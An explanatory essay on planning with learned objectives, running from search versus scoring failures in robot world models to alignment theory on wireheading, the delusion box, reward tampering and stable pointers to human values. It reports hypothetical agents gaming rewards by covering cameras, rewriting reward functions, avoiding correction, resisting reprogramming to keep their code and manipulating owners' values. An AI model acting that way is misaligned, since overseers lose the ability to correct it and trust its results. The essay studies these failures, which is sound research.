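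*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) defends best-of-n when the aim is a high win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answer beats another system's. A win rate counts a disastrous answer the same as one slightly worse than its rival, so a method can win most comparisons and still do badly on average if its rare mistakes are severe.

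## Is the fault in the search, the scorer or the inputs the scorer receives?

When a planner gets worse as it searches harder, the decline alone doesn't show its designers which part to repair. If they know one good plan for the task, they can learn more by scoring it with the planner's own scorer. If that plan scores higher than everything the planner tried, the search failed, because the planner would have chosen the plan if it had found it. Otherwise the scoring failed. In the example of the three plans, a planner that tried only B (score 8) had a search failure, since A scores 9. A planner that tried all three and chose C (score 12) had a scoring failure, and more searching would not have helped.

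*Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022) calls this the Optimization Verification test. For example, if a speech recogniser transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots", the engineer compares the two sentences' scores, then does the same for the system's other errors. If 95% of the errors come from the scorer, even a perfect search would remove only about 5% of them. The known plan need not be the best possible. If a program lands a helicopter roughly, its landing can be compared with a human pilot's smoother one.

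### Search failures on one task, scoring failures on another

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to simulated robots that plan from camera images. Their world models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, turn an image into a long list of numbers (an embedding) and predict how a sequence of actions will change it. The scorer is a cost function, mainly the squared distance between the predicted final embedding and the embedding of a goal image. The cross-entropy method searches for the actions with the lowest cost. The researchers cut most of their tasks from recorded demonstrations, so they already had solutions to those tasks.

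In PushT, a round pusher has to push a T-shaped block into a given position and finish in the right place itself. With DINO-WM, the planner failed 20 of 64 tasks. In 17 of the 20, the known solution had a lower cost than all 900 candidates that the researchers recorded from the search. They ran these candidates in the simulator and found that a perfect choice among them would have solved only the other three tasks. On 96 tasks from recordings that neither model saw in training, 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM were search failures.

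The result was the opposite on Metaworld, where a simulated arm opens doors and moves objects. The planner with DINO-WM failed 67 of 112 tasks, and in each failure it had tried at least one candidate whose cost was no higher than the known solution's. Either the scorer could be confusing good outcomes with bad ones, or the world model could be giving it false outcomes to rate. To find out which, Jia and colleagues used the same scorer on images of what really happened. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a better rating than a randomly chosen failure, which would be 0.5 for a coin toss. The scorer achieved 0.94 on real outcomes but only 0.54 on predicted ones, so the fault was in the inputs it received. The known solution ends exactly at the goal and should have a cost of 0, but its predicted outcome had a cost of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the planner's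 choices.

### Why the two diagnoses need opposite remedies

If the search failed, the planner needs more or better candidates, and the existing scorer can choose among them. If the scorer failed, extra candidates only give the planner more chances to pick an overrated one, so the designers need a better model or a way to choose without it. Jia and colleagues tested this by making the search four times as large. On PushT with DINO-WM, the larger search raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, it lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes with DINO-WM fell from 45 to 43. Successes with JEPA-WM rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

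The researchers then added recorded demonstrations that started and ended in positions similar to the task's to the planner's final candidates. On PushT, the planner then solved 78 tasks instead of 62 when it used DINO-WM, and 82 instead of 68 when it used JEPA-WM. All 30 newly solved tasks had been search failures. On Metaworld with DINO-WM, the same addition changed almost nothing, because a demonstration had the lowest predicted cost in only one task.

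On Metaworld, averaging the 30 nearest demonstrations and executing the result without using the model solved 127 of 168 new tasks. Using the model to choose one of the same 30 demonstrations solved only 84 with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM. Averaging helps because it cancels the demonstrations' individual errors. Suppose the demonstrations miss the ideal action by 1 unit on average and scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 3. A demonstration picked at random has an expected squared error of 1² + 3² = 10, while the average of 30 has 1² + 3²/30 = 1.3.

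Averaging fails when the separate plans can't be combined, as with the two paths around a tree. In Wall, where an agent must pass through a door, the demonstrations reach the door at different times, so their average usually hits the wall. The table compares averaging with a search that starts from the demonstrations. Where there are two figures, the first is for DINO-WM and the second for JEPA-WM.

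| Environment | Main type of failure | Tasks | Solved by search from demonstrations | Solved by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | Search | 96 | 80, 79 | 44 |
| Wall | Search | 64 | 59 | 3 |
| Metaworld | Scoring | 168 | 100, 102 | 127 |
| RoboCasa (a kitchen) | Scoring | 90 | 77 | 88 |

The kitchen result is weak evidence because a robot that stood still solved 69 of the 90 tasks. On Metaworld, averaging solved only 13 tasks without information about where the hand should end up, and most of its advantage over the search came from placing the hand correctly.

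The type of failure also depends on the world model. When Jia and colleagues reduced the precision of DINO-WM's predictor to 6 bits per number, the share of PushT failures due to scoring rose from 22% to 80%. At 4 bits, the search from demonstrations solved only 6 of 96 new tasks, down from 86 at full precision, while averaging solved 53 at every precision because it doesn't use the model. In all ten combinations of model and precision, a rule based on the diagnosis picked the method that solved more tasks. But comparing the two methods' success rates would have led to the same choices, so the diagnosis helped more to explain the results than to improve them.

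### Testing the search by replacing it

Designers who have no known solution can run a second planner with the same world model, scorer and computing budget. If it succeeds more often, the model did not force the extra failures of the first planner. Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, express this as a bound:

failures due to search ≥ failures of the usual planner − failures of the new planner

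The world models Yin and colleagues studied take actions in blocks of five, and in the training data the five actions in a block are usually similar. The usual planner draws all five independently, so they partly cancel. If each has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, compared with 0.89 in the PushT training data. The usual planner therefore seldom tries a long, steady push. Yin and colleagues' new planner draws one action per block and repeats it. Over three world models and three tasks, this reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts, so the search caused at least 55% of the original failures. The share was at least 74% on the two navigation tasks and at least 34% on PushT.

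These percentages are not comparable with those of Jia and colleagues, because the two methods classify overrated plans differently. Yin and colleagues also tried repeated actions in a planner that executes the single best-scoring candidate instead of the usual average of good candidates. Its successes on PushT fell from 52 to 34 out of 96. In the 24 tasks they examined, 35% of its five-step movements were outside the range of the training data. The median predicted cost of its plans was 0.13, but the states they reached had a median cost of 0.54. Under the known-solution test, such a failure would be a scoring failure if the bad plan had a lower cost than a good one, whereas Yin and colleagues count it as a search failure if another planner can avoid it.

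Better predictions don't fix a search failure. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a planner's learned predictions with the true dynamics and kept the cost and the search budget the same. Results barely improved, and on one task they got worse. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) describes a different limit, how far ahead the planner looks. A planner that looks five steps ahead tends to fail when its target is further away than that, even if it predicts with the real simulator. This also limits the known-solution test. In Metaworld's official version, the goal is too far away for any plan of the permitted length to reach. The first part of an expert's solution then never scores better than the planner's own candidates, so the result is classed as a scoring failure even though no candidate could have succeeded. Jia and colleagues therefore used shorter tasks.

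### A distance measure that reverses

The scorer on Metaworld worked well on real outcomes, but Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, studied one that did not. In TwoRoom, an agent has to reach a goal in one of two rooms joined by a door. A reproduction of LeWorldModel, a small world model that also plans by reducing the distance between embeddings, reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away.

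The fault was not in the predictions. The planner looked only 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the prediction error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. Singh then compared the distance between pairs of embeddings with the true distance between the positions they represent.

| True distance | Average distance between embeddings |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 60–80 | 20.0 |
| 100–120 | 20.7 |
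| 150–300 | 19.9 |

The measure is nearly flat beyond 80 units and falls slightly beyond 120, so a planner far from its goal can lower its cost by moving further away. In 26 of the 37 failures on distant goals, the agent finished further from the goal than it started. But the embeddings contained the agent's position, which a linear formula could recover almost perfectly (R² = 0.99).

Singh replaced only the distance measure and retrained nothing else. One replacement calculated the two positions with the linear formula and measured the distance between them. The other was a small neural network trained on recordings to estimate how many steps apart two images were. The table shows how often the planner reached goals 100 steps away, in 50 attempts each.

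| Distance measure | Singh's reproduction | Original authors' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Between embeddings | 26% | 14% |
| Between decoded positions | 88% | 70% |
| Learned number of steps | 98% | 34% |

In the reproduction, the learned measure did best, although it tracked straight-line distance less closely than the linear formula did. It put two points on opposite sides of the wall 24% further apart than two points in the same room with the same straight-line distance between them, and planning has to account for such detours.

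With the original model's weights, the simple formula did better than the learned measure. Singh had trained the learned measure on embeddings of real images, but the planner applied it to predicted embeddings. The original model's predictions were less accurate, and the learned measure's error was 74% larger on them than on real images. Singh then trained it on predicted embeddings as well, which reduced the difference to 11%. The 34% in the table is the result after this correction. A linear formula's error tends to grow more gradually on unfamiliar inputs than a neural network's does. The correction may also have been incomplete, because the extra predictions came from recorded actions, while the planner also scores unrecorded ones.

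These results all come from one small environment, with one training run per set of weights. Singh also compared four sets of weights and found that the planner reached distant goals more often when embedding distances matched true distances better. But those models also differed in several other ways.

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) proves that accurate prediction cannot guarantee a useful distance measure. Suppose one goal differs from the current state by 1 in the first coordinate of the embedding, and another differs by 2 in the second, so the first goal is nearer. Multiplying the first coordinate by ten throughout the model leaves its predictions exactly as good, but the distances become 10 and 2, so the second goal is now nearer. In the paper's TwoRoom tests, a learned estimate of the remaining steps raised success on distant goals from 13%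 to 73% with LeWorldModel, but success went from 52% to 49% with another world model, PLDM. A planner trained to improve plans using the same estimate reached 94% with PLDM, so much of the remaining fault there was probably in the search.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Training keeps the average error of a scorer or world model low on recorded situations, but the planner then gives it different inputs. The planner favours inputs with the best scores, including any that large errors make look better than they are. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) makes this argument about robot planning, and warns that a low predicted distance to the goal is not enough evidence that a plan will reach it. Bakshi and Bose encountered the same problem with learned rewards, so they tested their scorers on the planner's own proposals.

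The mismatch makes ordinary accuracy tests a poor guide to planning. According to *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026), a world model's error on held-out data had almost no correlation with how well planners performed when using it. Its accuracy on the states that a planner's candidates could reach predicted their performance much better.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) had earlier described a related problem in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to choose actions. They point out in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that designers usually train the model to predict the next state but use it to obtain reward. To show how much reward can fall without a loss of accuracy, they took a model for balancing a pole on a cart and altered only its last layer, searching for changes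 that lowered the reward without making the predictions worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while accuracy on the validation data rose slightly. Ordinary training is not designed to find such a model, but the experiment shows that the usual accuracy measure can't rule one out.

Lambert and colleagues suggest giving more weight in training to states near a successful path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires already having a successful path. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many remedies that followed.

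MuZero uses one such remedy. Its model predicts the quantities its planner needs, which are rewards, the value of positions and the moves that a search would favour, rather than the next image of the game. Even so, *What model does MuZero learn?* found that the model's value estimates were less accurate for sequences of moves that MuZero was unlikely to play. In two of the three games tested, models from early in training also gave inaccurate value estimates for the better policies that the same agent learned later. Such an agent can't find the better policy by planning, because its model doesn't show that the policy is better.

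Without MuZero's policy prior, a search that relied on the learned model alone failed completely in two of the games. In the third, the errors along the paths the search explored were smaller with the prior. These results support the earlier suggestion that the prior protects the planner from its model's errors, but the prior also keeps the planner close to its existing behavior.

### Making the planner's samples resemble the training data

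If the trouble comes from unfamiliar inputs, designers can change which inputs the planner produces. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot with eight joints. The training data contain coordinated steps, but the planner starts by drawing a random number for each joint from a Gaussian distribution, which makes the robot twitch. The world model then has to predict the results of movements that are not in its training data.

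Their solution is to train a network that turns short sequences of actions into codes, called skills, and turns skills back into actions. Training pushes the skills towards the same Gaussian distribution that the planner draws from. A random draw then decodes into a movement like those in the data, adapted to the robot's current position. The paper proves that in any given state

average error on the planner's first samples ≤ average error on training skills + B × √(KL/2)

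Here B is the largest possible error, and KL measures how far the training skills in that state are from the planner's distribution. The second term is a tenth of B when the KL is 0.02, but it equals B when the KL is 2, which makes the guarantee useless because the error can never exceed B anyway.

Planning with skills raised average success from 42% to 62% on goals 80 steps away, across three world models and four tasks. In a maze, the four-legged robot reached 38% of goals two cells away, up from 0.4%. Skills didn't help when the researchers removed the part of training that matches the skills to the planner's distribution. Including that part made the model no more accurate on the training data, but usually more accurate on the planner's first samples.

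The guarantee covers only those first samples and one step of prediction, so further search can leave the safe region again. In TwoRoom, choosing the best plan from a single round of samples reached 94% of goals 80 steps away, while repeatedly refining plans with the cross-entropy method reached 69%. Prediction accuracy also doesn't explain all of the improvement, since success on distant goals in PushT rose although the predictions got no better, perhaps because skills also restrict the search to sensible movements.

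### What a planner does when its objective breaks

Beren Millidge expects the same mismatch in far more capable agents. He thinks nobody can write down in advance a utility function that correctly values every situation such an agent might imagine, even for a goal as simple as making paperclips. So the agent will have to learn its utility function from examples, and its planner will exploit the function's errors, as Turner's actor exploits those of its grader. Even if the utility function is perfect, the planner can exploit errors in the world model.

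Millidge expects a planner that optimizes a learned function far outside its training data to overfit to noise, making the agent's actions incoherent. He finds some comfort in this, because the quality of the utility function would then limit how much the agent could achieve by searching harder. One reader replied that an agent that makes the best decisions according to any utility function, however strange, will act coherently. A broken function could give a stable, high value to something its designers never intended, and the agent would pursue it competently.

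The robot experiments contain small examples of both kinds of error. On Metaworld, the model's choice among 30 demonstrations solved about 50% of tasks, little better than the 45% solved by a random pick. In TwoRoom the error was systematic, and the agent often ended up further from its goal. Millidge's limit covers only errors that change from one plan to the next. Those mostly waste the agent's effort, but an error that persists can act like a goal of its own.

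Millidge also hopes that a learned utility function will generalise about as well as the agent's other abilities, since designers would build both from similar networks and train them similarly. But MuZero's model and planner came from the same training, and the model still misjudged moves that the agent rarely made. Millidge says the main question is whether the learned function stays reliable when the planner optimises against it.

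## Should the objective refer to rewards, the agent's model or the world?

A learned objective could stay reliable under any amount of search and still measure the wrong thing if it takes the wrong input. A cleaning robot's objective might depend on its reward signals, its camera images, the dirt in its model of the room or the dirt in the room itself. A plan that scores well on one of these usually scores well on the others, but there are exceptions, and a perfect search will find them.

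Suppose a robot has ten hours and a floor with ten dirty patches. At the end of each hour, a reward program checks the camera image and gives 10 points minus 1 for every dirty patch in view. The robot can clean two patches an hour, which earns 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points in the first five hours and 10 points in each remaining hour, for a total of 80. It can instead cover the camera at the start and earn 100, because a black image shows no dirt.

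One agent maximises the reward signals it expects to receive, so it covers the camera. A second agent applies its current objective (10 minus the number of dirty patches) to the floor its model predicts, and the model predicts that covering the camera leaves the floor dirty. A third agent has to learn what the designers value and tries to maximise that. It might assign a 90% probability to the designers wanting a clean floor and 10% to their wanting a clean image.

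| Plan | Sum of reward signals | Present objective, predicted floor | Expected value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Cover the camera | 100 | 0 | 10 |

The third agent would also cover the camera if it were more than 80% sure that the designers wanted a clean image. It has a reason to ask them what they want, because knowing the answer would raise its expected result to 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 100 = 82.

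Designers care about states of the world, but an agent has only its history of actions and observations. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, compare the two by converting the designers' utility function into one that takes histories:

converted utility(history) = expected true utility, given the history

Two worlds that produce the same history get the same score. If someone switches the robot on with its camera already covered, no function of what the robot has seen and done can score a clean floor differently from a dirty one.

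### Learning what to value

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed an agent of the third kind. According to *Value learning*, a LessWrong entry, he argued that a reinforcement learner maximises specific rewards, which can diverge from what its designers value. His agent considers all possible utility functions U and weights each by its probability given the history h:

value of a plan = Σ_h P(h | plan) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

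Taking over a reward signal doesn't help this agent unless a probable utility function values doing so. But *Value learners and wireheading*, a critique on the same forum, points out that the inner sum depends only on h, so it amounts to one fixed utility function over histories. The designers decide how the agent will score every possible history when they write the rule for P(U | h), and Dewey's formula doesn't specify that rule. The critique adds that an agent can drift into something like wireheading if it starts with one utility function and revises it step by step.

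Wireheading means seizing control of one's own reward signal. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats that could stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains through an electrode neglected to eat.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study a more general temptation. They imagine a device between the world and the agent's sensors that the agent can program to turn any observation into any other. The camera cover is a crude version of this delusion box. They give the box to four agents modelled on AIXI:

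- The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent has a goal defined by observations, so it produces the right observations itself if that is quicker than achieving the goal.
- The prediction-seeking agent fills its senses with a sequence that is easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many theories of the world as possible. It doesn't use the box consistently, because it learns little from signals it wrote itself.

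Let r be the average reward the first agent could earn honestly. The agent will use the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. For a robot that can earn 80% of the maximum reward by cleaning, this probability is about 83%.

Ring and Orseau argue for these claims mostly without full proofs. They identify a problem but don't solve it, since an agent that only seeks knowledge won't do tasks like cleaning floors. But they show that replacing rewards with a goal defined over observations is not enough. Dewey's utility functions also take histories as input, so his agent is safe only if the probable utility functions assign value based on more than appearances.

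Ring and Orseau then let the world alter the agent's code. In one special case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve its own code. A robot that had covered its camera might therefore try to stop anyone from removing the cover or reprogramming it.

### Utility computed from a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, develops the second kind of agent. He begins with his dogs, which are out of sight. He believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how happy they are from this belief and not from anything he can see. His agent likewise infers the most probable model q from its history, estimates the hidden states z of the world, and averages their utilities:

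u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)

In Hibbard's main example, three on-off variables run through a repeating cycle, with a 1% chance of a disturbance at each step. The agent sees two of the variables and earns 1 whenever its action matches the third. It can overwrite what it sees, but it would then have to guess the third variable from old observations. Those become less reliable over time, because the chance that nothing has disturbed the cycle falls to about 37% after 100 steps. Hibbard proves that this agent leaves its sensors alone. The cleaning robot has a similar reason to keep its lens clear, because it needs to see the dirt to remove it.

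The argument depends on the agent needing new information. In a world without chance, an agent that has learned an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. Hibbard also proves his result only for particular examples. Designers using his approach face the problem Byrnes raised about paperclips, since the agent starts without the concepts its goal needs. They must describe what they care about and hope the description matches something the agent learns, but it might match nothing or several things. For example, a utility function about John Smith's health needs a model in which the agent can find both John Smith and his health.

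Errors in the model also become errors in the utility. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while trying to dry his hair. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that a learned model is always an approximation, so a utility function computed from it is also approximate. Model-based utility removes the motive for self-delusion, but the model's mistakes can still mislead the planner, as in the robot experiments where the scorer received false predictions.

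### When the model changes

An agent that keeps learning may replace the model in which its goal was defined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In the paper's example, an agent that knows classical physics wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything.

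De Blanc's remedy is to translate the new model's states into the old one's. For each new state, a map φ gives a probability distribution over old states, and the new utility is the average of the old ones:

U_new(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U_old(old state)

A program searches for this map and a reverse map together. It tries to make each model, once translated, predict the same movements and observations as the other.

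He tested the method on an agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor of four squares, and which then learns that there are five. The best map from ten runs matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, matched the second and fourth squares with the old second and third, and split the middle square about equally between those two. This preserved the goal, with the right end still worth 1 and every other square 0. But if the goal had been to stand on the old third square, the new fourth square would be worth 1 and the middle one about a half, and nothing about the corridor determines whether those values are correct.

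De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also preserves the models' predictions, which may not be what the designers cared about. Byrnes warns that nobody can predict when such a crisis will come. An AI might be scrupulously helpful for seven years, then read a philosophy book and find that it values rocks as much as people.

A change in how an agent encodes its beliefs can reverse its goal. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that represents 90% confidence in one state of the world as (0.9, 0.1). If retraining swaps the two numbers, a reward function that takes them as input will encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world has changed.

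### Reward tampering

Everitt and colleagues separate two ways of corrupting a reward. The cleaning robot would tamper with the reward function if it rewrote the program to give 100 points an hour, and with the function's input if it covered the camera. They use causal diagrams to study these incentives. An agent can have an incentive to influence something, such as its reward function, only if a chain of causes leads from its actions, through that thing, to its objective, though such a chain doesn't guarantee an incentive.

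In the main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. It gets corrected if the agent passes the user, and the agent can also change it by stepping on certain squares. The table shows what each design does when it plans perfectly.

| Design | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximises future reward signals | Changes the function to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
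| Uses its present function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores later changes to it | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
| Learns the intended reward from the user | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The second and third designs are both versions of the agent that applies its present objective to predicted futures. The one that plans for later changes predicts that a correction would make it collect diamonds, which its present function rates badly, so it avoids the correction. The other plans as if its present function would govern all its future actions, so it predicts no benefit from blocking a change. Its owner can correct it, but it also won't protect its objective from accidental changes.

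These results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read the function, the agent might rewrite the function to convince them that it would cooperate.

The learning agent has an incentive to get the most revealing information it can from the user, which is mostly desirable but could lead it to interrogate the user by force. It also never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how the user's statements relate to that reward. The designers have to specify the relation, and if they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction. An alternative agent predicts which reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. It can learn to make this prediction, but it may ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under that policy.

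To study input tampering, Everitt and colleagues let the agent add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to the camera lens. One remedy is a reward function that reads the whole history and gives reward only if the agent takes exactly the right steps, but the designers could then program those steps directly. Another, proposed by Hibbard, is to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent that calculates reward this way, using its current reward function and model and ignoring later changes to both, has no incentive to tamper with its inputs or its reward function. The reward function must still interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. The paper leaves open how to specify a good reward function and whether training would produce an agent that pursues it.

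### Stable pointers to human values

An agent that learns what people value may have a reason to change what they value. Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem* calls wireheading by the AI the easy problem, because designers can solve it by having the agent rate plans with its current utility function. The hard problem is that the AI might wirehead people by making their values easier to satisfy. If the cleaning robot's objective is whatever its owner wants at the end of the day, and it can persuade the owner to want only a clean image, it can earn 100 instead of 80. Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) works out when some value-learning agents face this kind of problem and constructs an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

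Demski wants a stable pointer, a reference to human values that doesn't give the AI a reason to tamper with them. He considers several. In one, the AI would serve only what a person wants at this moment, which it can no longer influence. Its goal would then change whenever the person's wants changed, so its plans could conflict over time as much as a person's do. The AI could instead serve what the person wanted when they switched it on. That goal is stable, but the AI might then manipulate the person's later self or resist being switched off.

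A third proposal removes any manipulative influence from the AI's model before the AI makes a decision. Suppose Sally and Ben are in the same room and equally easy to manipulate, but the AI must not manipulate Sally. The AI would expect a remark to influence Ben but not Sally, even though it would affect both in the same way, so its plans might make no sense in the real world. Demski thinks there is probably no perfect solution if manipulation is always possible.

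### Values defined inside a person's own model

John Wentworth raises a problem that would remain even without tampering. People value things in their own models of the world, and an AI's model may not contain those things. Human values are a function of latent variables, which are the unobserved parts of a model that explain the observations. The objective therefore has to be translated into the AI's model, and an exact translation may not exist.

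Demski illustrates this with depression. People talk about it as a single hidden cause, but many psychologists think it is a set of conditions that reinforce one another. Suppose people could only understand it as one thing, while an AI understood the separate conditions and had no variable for depression. The AI should not try to convince people that their depression is cured. But if it adopted their cruder model, it would treat them less effectively than it could.

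Wentworth suggests looking for the most faithful translation between the two models, much as de Blanc did for the corridor. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, in which case the AI should fail gracefully instead of using the best bad one. He proposes that the AI use models that people believe track the things they care about. For example, someone can trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge depression better than they can, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. This standard doesn't require the two models to match, but it relies on people judging correctly which models to trust.

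In a harder case, a society teaches that people should be honest, work hard and not kill their relatives because this keeps their ancestors' ghosts happy. If its members learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep those values without the explanation, drop every value they had justified by ghosts, or try to work out what they would have valued anyway. An AI could predict which they would do, but the members might not trust their own reaction. One commenter thought the example contrived, because most of a person's values, such as protecting their family, don't depend on ghosts and would still work.

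Others have argued that AIs already understand what people mean by ordinary sentences, and language models are good evidence for that. Wentworth answers that understanding is not enough. An AI trained to maximise how often he presses a button may know exactly what he means by a fusion power generator and still give him a design with side effects that he won't notice until after he has pressed the button. The designers must also find the right concept in the AI and connect its behaviour to that concept, which retargeting and hand-set values are meant to do.

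### Rewards and value functions

Many reinforcement learners plan with a learned value function. In an exchange with Byrnes, Demski pointed out that this is a different type of thing from a reward function. A reward function rates one moment, while a value function estimates the total reward still to come, so the two should not be expected to match. Suppose the reward each second is a child's height above the ground in metres. A child who goes down a three-metre slide gets 3 in the first second and 0 in each of the next nine, so the value over ten seconds is 3. A child who sits on a one-metre wall gets only 1 each second, which adds up to a value of 10.

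A value function V is correct, for a given reward function r and a given model of how states follow one another, if it satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(state) = r(state) + Σ P(next state | state) × V(next state)

The sum runs over possible next states, and V is zero once the episode ends. This defines "matching" precisely, but only relative to a model. If the model is wrong, a value function can satisfy the equation and still mispredict the rewards the agent will get. Demski also wanted a stricter standard for alignment that requires the value function's estimates to be good on average and almost never catastrophically wrong.

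Byrnes accepted the correction. In the design he had in mind, as in his steered optimisers, rewards only adjust the value function the agent uses to plan, so the agent may come to want rewards for their own sake but doesn't have to.

### Byrnes's dilemma

This design leads to a dilemma that Byrnes describes in his essays on brain-like AI. If the value function learns to predict the reward from every plan perfectly, it will rate a plan to hack the reward system very highly, and the agent will carry it out. If it doesn't predict reward perfectly, it is misaligned with the reward by definition. For example, if the cleaning robot's value function gives covering the camera its true reward of 100, the robot will cover the camera. If the value function gives it 0, the prediction is wrong by 100.

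The predictions are either perfect or not, so the two cases cover every possibility, but each conclusion has exceptions. A robot with perfect predictions would seize the reward only if doing so yielded more reward than cleaning. If the reward program gave 0 for a black image, an accurate value function would rate cleaning higher, at least until the robot found another method, such as taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most defences of this kind.

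The dilemma also assumes that the value function predicts the signal the agent will receive. It could instead predict what the present reward program would give for each imagined future, as in two of the designs in the grid. A value function that did this perfectly would still assign no benefit to rewriting the program. This alone wouldn't stop the robot from covering its camera, because the present program rates images. To prevent that, the program would have to rate the predicted state of the floor instead.

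Byrnes judges each change to the value function by whether it brings the function closer to what the designers intended, so he doesn't think a mismatch with the reward must be bad. He does consider it bad when a change makes hacking the reward system more attractive, even though the change improves the function's predictions. The designers therefore want a value function that correctly predicts the reward for cleaning but not the reward for covering the camera. Past rewards can't teach the robot this distinction, because "I like reward signals" fits them as well as "I like clean floors" does. Similarly, the agent can't tell a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught.

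In 2025, Byrnes argued that the problem comes from what he calls behaviourist rewards, which depend only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. He believes that for brain-like AI, such rewards always lead to severe misalignment, and that the only hope is to make rewards depend partly on what the agent is thinking. For example, an interpretability system could detect the thought of covering the camera and lower the reward before the robot acted. In the January 2026 revision of his chapter on alignment, Byrnes keeps the dilemma and this conclusion but says that many plans of this kind will still fail. He also warns that an agent aware of its own motives might steer its learning by choosing its thoughts, which the new reward function would use as input.

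## Do trained networks contain a search whose objective can be changed?

Designers who have settled what an objective should refer to still have to get it into the agent. Retargeting would do this by finding a search inside a trained network and giving it a new aim. Whether that can work depends on three questions:

1. Does the network look ahead, so that later steps affect what it does now?
2. Does it compare alternatives by some score and choose the better one?
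3. Can someone replace that score, or the goal behind it, while the search keeps working?

A network may look ahead without comparing alternatives, and it may compare alternatives by one objective without being able to use another. A cyclist, for example, may think about the turn after next without considering any other route, or may compare two routes by time without knowing how to find the flattest. Retargeting requires something like a cyclist who can plan for speed, flatness or scenery on request. Most of the evidence comes from small networks that play games, because researchers can check their plans against known rules.

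### Plans inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. DRC, the network researchers have studied most, is recurrent, meaning it carries an internal state from one step to the next. It runs through its three layers three times before each move. It was trained with rewards for solving levels and has no built-in world model or search procedure. Yet it solves more levels when given extra time before its first move, which led its designers to suspect that it plans.

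Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans with linear probes. A linear probe is a simple formula, fitted to examples, that predicts a fact from a network's activations (the numbers its units produce). For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer holds for that square, and did far better than a probe given only the board.

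Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some levels, a short but blocked route appeared first, and a longer one then replaced it. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate.

To test whether these plans control behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short path and a long path to the solution. They changed the activations so that the squares on the short path were marked "never" and the start of the long path was marked as part of the planned route. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long path. The table compares the success rates of edits to each layer with those of random vectors of similar size.

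| Layer | Agent walks the long way | With random vectors | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead and acts on what it finds. But the edits specified a route, and the agent still pushed boxes onto targets, so the edits changed its plan and not its goal. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network of a different design and in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether ordinary networks learn to plan in ordinary environments.

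### How the network compares routes

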